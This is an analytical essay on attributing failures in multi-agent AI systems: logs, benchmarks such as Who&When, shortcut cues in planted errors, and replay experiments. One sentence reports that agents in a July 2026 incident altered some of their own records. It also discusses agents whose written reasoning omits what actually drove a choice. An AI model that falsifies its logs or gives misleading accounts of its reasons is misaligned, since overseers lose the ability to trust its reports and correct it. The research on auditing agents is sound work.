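Agents can leave more complete records than any human firm keeps, because people settle many things in unrecorded conversations or in their heads. Those who expect agents to act like a single planner cite this as support for their view. But a record of what happened may not show what caused it or what anyone was trying to achieve.

### A log, a cause and a reason

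A log records what happened. A cause is something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. A reason is a member's aim, together with their belief that the chosen option would serve it.

A test case in *TRACE* (2026) shows how the cause of a choice can differ from the agent's reason for it. An agent has to process an invoice for $45,000. Its instruction file sends invoices under $50,000 to the ordinary payments team, but the company's current policy sets that limit at $25,000, so the invoice should have gone to the purchasing department for review. The log shows that the agent read the file and passed the invoice on. The outdated file caused the error, since the agent would presumably have routed the invoice correctly if the file had listed the current limit. The agent's reason was to follow the company's rules, and it was mistaken only about what they were. Anyone who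 searches the log for the agent that made the mistake may overlook the outdated file.

A complete log of the 1972 garbage can simulation would not show a purpose behind any choice, because the simulated participants have no goals. In the earlier example of a decision by flight, the organization made choice A when it did because both problems attached to that choice had moved to choice B. Anyone can print every step and every number, and can rerun the program without choice B to confirm this cause.

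An emergent choice can therefore be fully traceable. A shop owner who compares three suppliers on the walk home and then phones the best one has chosen deliberately but left almost no record. Complete records may still help someone find out whether a choice was deliberate.

### What the log has to contain

Many logs contain only what the agents wrote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to also record what each agent read. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it became inevitable. An AI investigator then tried to identify both from the records. With only the agents' outputs, it named the right agent in 54% of failures and the right step in 17%. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised these figures to 66% and 30%.

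The café in Stockholm shows why the inputs matter. A list of the agent's orders would show that it repeatedly ordered the same supplies, which could mean that it expected more customers, misread the stock or forgot the earlier orders. Only a record of its context when it placed each order could confirm Petersson's suspicion that it had forgotten them.

The records also have to be genuine, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July 2026 incident had altered some of theirs.

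### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, which has become the standard test of it. The test contains 184 failed runs in which groups of agents tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a new team for the question. The other 58 came from one team that people had designed.

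Zhang, Yin and colleagues define the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking this error in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

GPT-4o then tried to find the same errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly narrowing the log to the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading everything at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading step by step worked best for naming the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

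Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model for this work. To get enough examples, they gave another model, DeepSeek-R1, the right answers to failed runs and had it go through each run from the beginning, proposing a small correction at each step. After each correction, the agents ran again from that step. The first correction that led to success marked the decisive error. They also took successful runs and put an error into one step, so they knew where the error was. Together, the two methods gave them more than 2,000 examples.

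Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, without special training. One agent turns the log into a map of who did what and which later work relied on earlier mistakes. Another then follows the map backwards from the failure and checks each link against the log. The table shows how often each method was right on Who&When without knowing the correct answer to the original question:

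| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, best of three ways | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| Opus 5, plain log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Opus 5, with the map | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

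Accuracy at identifying the right step in the generated teams' logs has more than tripled since GPT-4o's attempt, and most of the gain came with a better model reading a plain log. But those logs have at most ten steps. The hand-built team's logs are longer and closer to what a company would have to search, and the best method still identifies the wrong step in 41 of those 58 runs.

Small differences in the table mean little because results depend on how researchers present the log. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the right step for the generated teams 39% of the time in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests. In Bakish and colleagues' tests, it did so 21% of the time with plain logs and 48% when consecutive steps by the same agent were grouped.

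A company may not need to know the exact step where an error occurred. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' tests, all three methods identified which member of the hand-built team made the most decisive errors overall, though they were often wrong about individual runs. That would be enough to decide which agent to repair first, but not to explain why the company chose a particular supplier.

### Clues that give the answer away

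High scores can also come from clues that have little to do with causes. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a newer test, Who&When Pro, whose makers produced errors by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, a simple program found the faulty step every time by looking at the words of each step separately. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8% of them. The program never compared steps, so it couldn't have detected that one contradicted another.

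In these games, the agent's written reasoning also happened to stop after the planted error, so in 99.7% of runs the last step with any reasoning was the faulty one. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs came to depend on this pattern. They scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because attribution there is "nearly saturated", but near-perfect scores may partly reflect such clues.

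Planted errors may be a poor guide to the errors agents make on their own. On another test with both kinds, a program that read only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. AgenTracer was trained partly on planted errors but did well on the natural failures in Who&When, so it seems to have learned more than how to recognize planted sentences.

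### Is there one cause to find?

Many agent failures have no single step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Success depended on the final state of a database, so they could check after every change whether the agent could still complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step after which it could not. In most of the others, the agent handed the customer to a person when it could still have completed the task.

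Naagarajan and Streif mark such a failure at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. A rule that always picks the last step, whatever the record contains, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on these failures. It did hardly better than chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step. These were single agents, but groups also fail by omission. In the phone service, neither agent mentioned the format for usernames, so nobody can point to a message that caused the problem.

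Even when there is a clear mistake, the cause of a failure depends on how "cause" is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Zhang, Yin and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, so they would blame the agent that invented the fact. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the group could still have recovered until the check failed. Both answers are reasonable, and which one is more useful depends on whether an engineer wants to reduce invented facts or improve the checks.

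Experts often disagree about which steps to blame for a failure when they aren't given a definition of what counts. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, 16.2% were blamed by all three and 56.1% by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about how the agents should proceed. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

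*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found much more agreement. Three people labelled 486 failed runs, and at least two of them chose the same critical error in 98.2% of the customer service runs and 91.9% of the programming runs. The results are compatible because people can often agree on the worst mistake without agreeing on a full list, and two out of three is an easier standard than all three. The tasks also differed, and a customer service task with fixed rules leaves less room for disagreement than an open question that a team can approach in several ways.

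Organizations will often find several possible causes for a bad result. In Shen and colleagues' news task, an investigator could blame the agent that misstated the limit, the agent that ranked misinformation first, or whoever kept them from seeing each other's work. Changing any of these might have improved the result. With a complete log, investigators can list all three causes, but they still have to decide which matters most for their purpose.

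### Does the written reasoning give the reason?

An agent's written reasoning helps investigators. When Xu and Gao deleted it from the 311 game runs, the share of runs in which three AI models found the planted error fell from 56–59% to 11–15%.

An investigator can identify the faulty step from an agent's reasoning and still be wrong about why the agent took it. In one of these runs, the agent declared a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step noted that the book wasn't there. Who&When Pro had caused the error by adding an instruction to the prompt, but someone reading the agent's reasoning might conclude that the agent had lost track of the book.

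Sometimes an agent's reasoning contradicts its action, which is one of the most common failures Cemri and colleagues recorded. That mismatch is visible in the trace, but a hidden influence is harder to notice. For example, a purchasing agent with GPT-4o's habit of favouring the option labelled A could pick supplier A because of the label, then write a paragraph about reliability that might be true of the supplier but doesn't explain the choice.

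Naagarajan and Streif offer indirect evidence that transcripts leave something out. They scored each run by how far the numbers inside the model strayed from those in successful runs. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, both picked at random, the failed run had the higher score 79% of the time (chance would give 50%). With a similar score based on the wording of the agent's messages, the figure was only 55%. So the model's internal state contained signs of trouble that this measure of the text missed. But the measure compared only the general wording, and a careful reader might have noticed more. The gap was also much smaller for runs that failed without any error message from a tool, at 62% for the internal score and 58% for the text score.

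None of these results measures how often an agent's stated reason is the one that drove its choice. Researchers can't rely on the agent's account to find that out, so they have to change something and see whether the choice changes. Suppose an agent writes that it picked supplier A for its low price. If it still picks A after someone raises A's price above the others', the price did not determine the choice. If it switches suppliers when someone lists the same quotes in a different order, yet cites the price both times, its explanation left out the effect of the order.

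### What a replay adds

Agents can repeat a decision in such tests because a replay gives them the same messages and no memory of the first attempt. Human organizations cannot rerun their past choices this way. President Kennedy's committee could not meet again without remembering how the Cuban missile crisis had ended, so historians can only argue about what it would have done with different information.

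So far, replay has helped only a little in finding faulty steps. When Chen and colleagues let their AI investigator rerun the agents from suspected steps, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more correct answers in 220. But that method mostly checked one suspected step at a time. Repeating a whole decision many times can instead show how much the choice depended on timing and how much on the goal.

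The following example is invented. A firm's agents have to choose a packaging supplier from A, B and C, and their instructions are to keep costs low. Over one morning, three quotes, a complaint about late deliveries and a reminder about the budget arrive in their shared channel. The agents choose A. An investigator replays the morning 40 times with the messages in their original order, then 40 times with the order shuffled anew each time:

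| 40 replays each | A | B | C | Chance that two replays agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0.905 |
| Shuffled order | 19 | 14 | 7 | 0.379 |

The last column is the sum of the squared shares. For the original order, it is

(38/40)² + (2/40)² = 0.905,

and for the shuffled order it is

(19/40)² + (14/40)² + (7/40)² = 0.379.

With three suppliers, the lowest possible value is 0.333, when each wins equally often. The choice looked almost certain when the messages kept their original order and nearly random when they didn't, so timing mattered a great deal. If the agents had picked at random among the three, counts at least as uneven as 19, 14 and 7 would occur about 7% of the time.

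The high agreement in the original order isn't evidence of a plan, because the 1972 program always produces the same result when problems and choices arrive in the same order, even though its participants plan nothing. Agreement in shuffled order wouldn't prove a plan either. Ashery and colleagues paired Llama 3 agents at random, and the populations still settled on the same letter every time, though no agent had set out to establish it.

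The investigator therefore also has to change the objective. Suppose A is the cheapest supplier and C the fastest. The investigator rewrites the instructions to ask for fast delivery and reuses the same 40 shuffled orders, so that timing cannot explain a change in the results. If C now wins 30 times instead of 7, the choice mostly follows the objective, even though timing still decides some cases. If the counts stay near 19, 14 and 7, the objective has little influence, even if the agents wrote about keeping costs low.

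A deliberate choice also requires comparing options. To test whether the agents do this, the investigator can restore the original instructions and cut B's price well below A's. Agents that compare prices should then choose B more often. If they don't, they may be following the objective in some cruder way, such as accepting the first quote advertised as cheap.

### Where replay stops working

Replay costs money, and explaining the one purchase in the example takes 160 runs, including those with the lower price for B. That may be reasonable if each run takes the agents a few minutes. But the port of Bun cost about $165,000, so 40 replays of it would cost about $6.6 million. A company can save money by replaying only the last stretch before a decision, but everything earlier then stays fixed, including any accident of timing that had already settled the matter.

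Random variation limits how well replays can explain a single choice. In two of the 40 replays in the original order, the agents chose B. If the real agents had chosen B, the replays would show that this was unusual but not why it happened that day. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. If the agents choose a disastrous supplier once in 100 runs, there is a 67% chance that they won't choose it in any of 40 replays.

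Random variation can also put the blame on the wrong step. As described, AgenTracer's procedure tries one correction at each step and stops at the first success. Suppose a failed task succeeds 10% of the time when the agents simply try again, and five harmless steps come before the real mistake. The chance that one of the harmless steps gets the blame is then

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Running each correction several times would reduce this risk, but would also multiply the cost.

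The most serious limit is that nobody can reset the outside world. Prices change, suppliers remember earlier emails, and customers keep the refunds they have received. An investigator can feed the agents recorded replies, but these work only as long as the agents ask the same questions. If an agent asks a supplier something new, the investigator needs a simulated supplier to answer, and the simulation can affect the results. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, the score based on wording ranked a failed run above a successful one 81% of the time when GPT-4o played the customer, but 55% of the time when another model did.

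Replays are therefore most reliable for choices agents make before they send anything outside the firm, such as ranking three quotes they have already received. They are much less reliable for a month in the Stockholm café, where the agent's emails changed what officials and suppliers did next.
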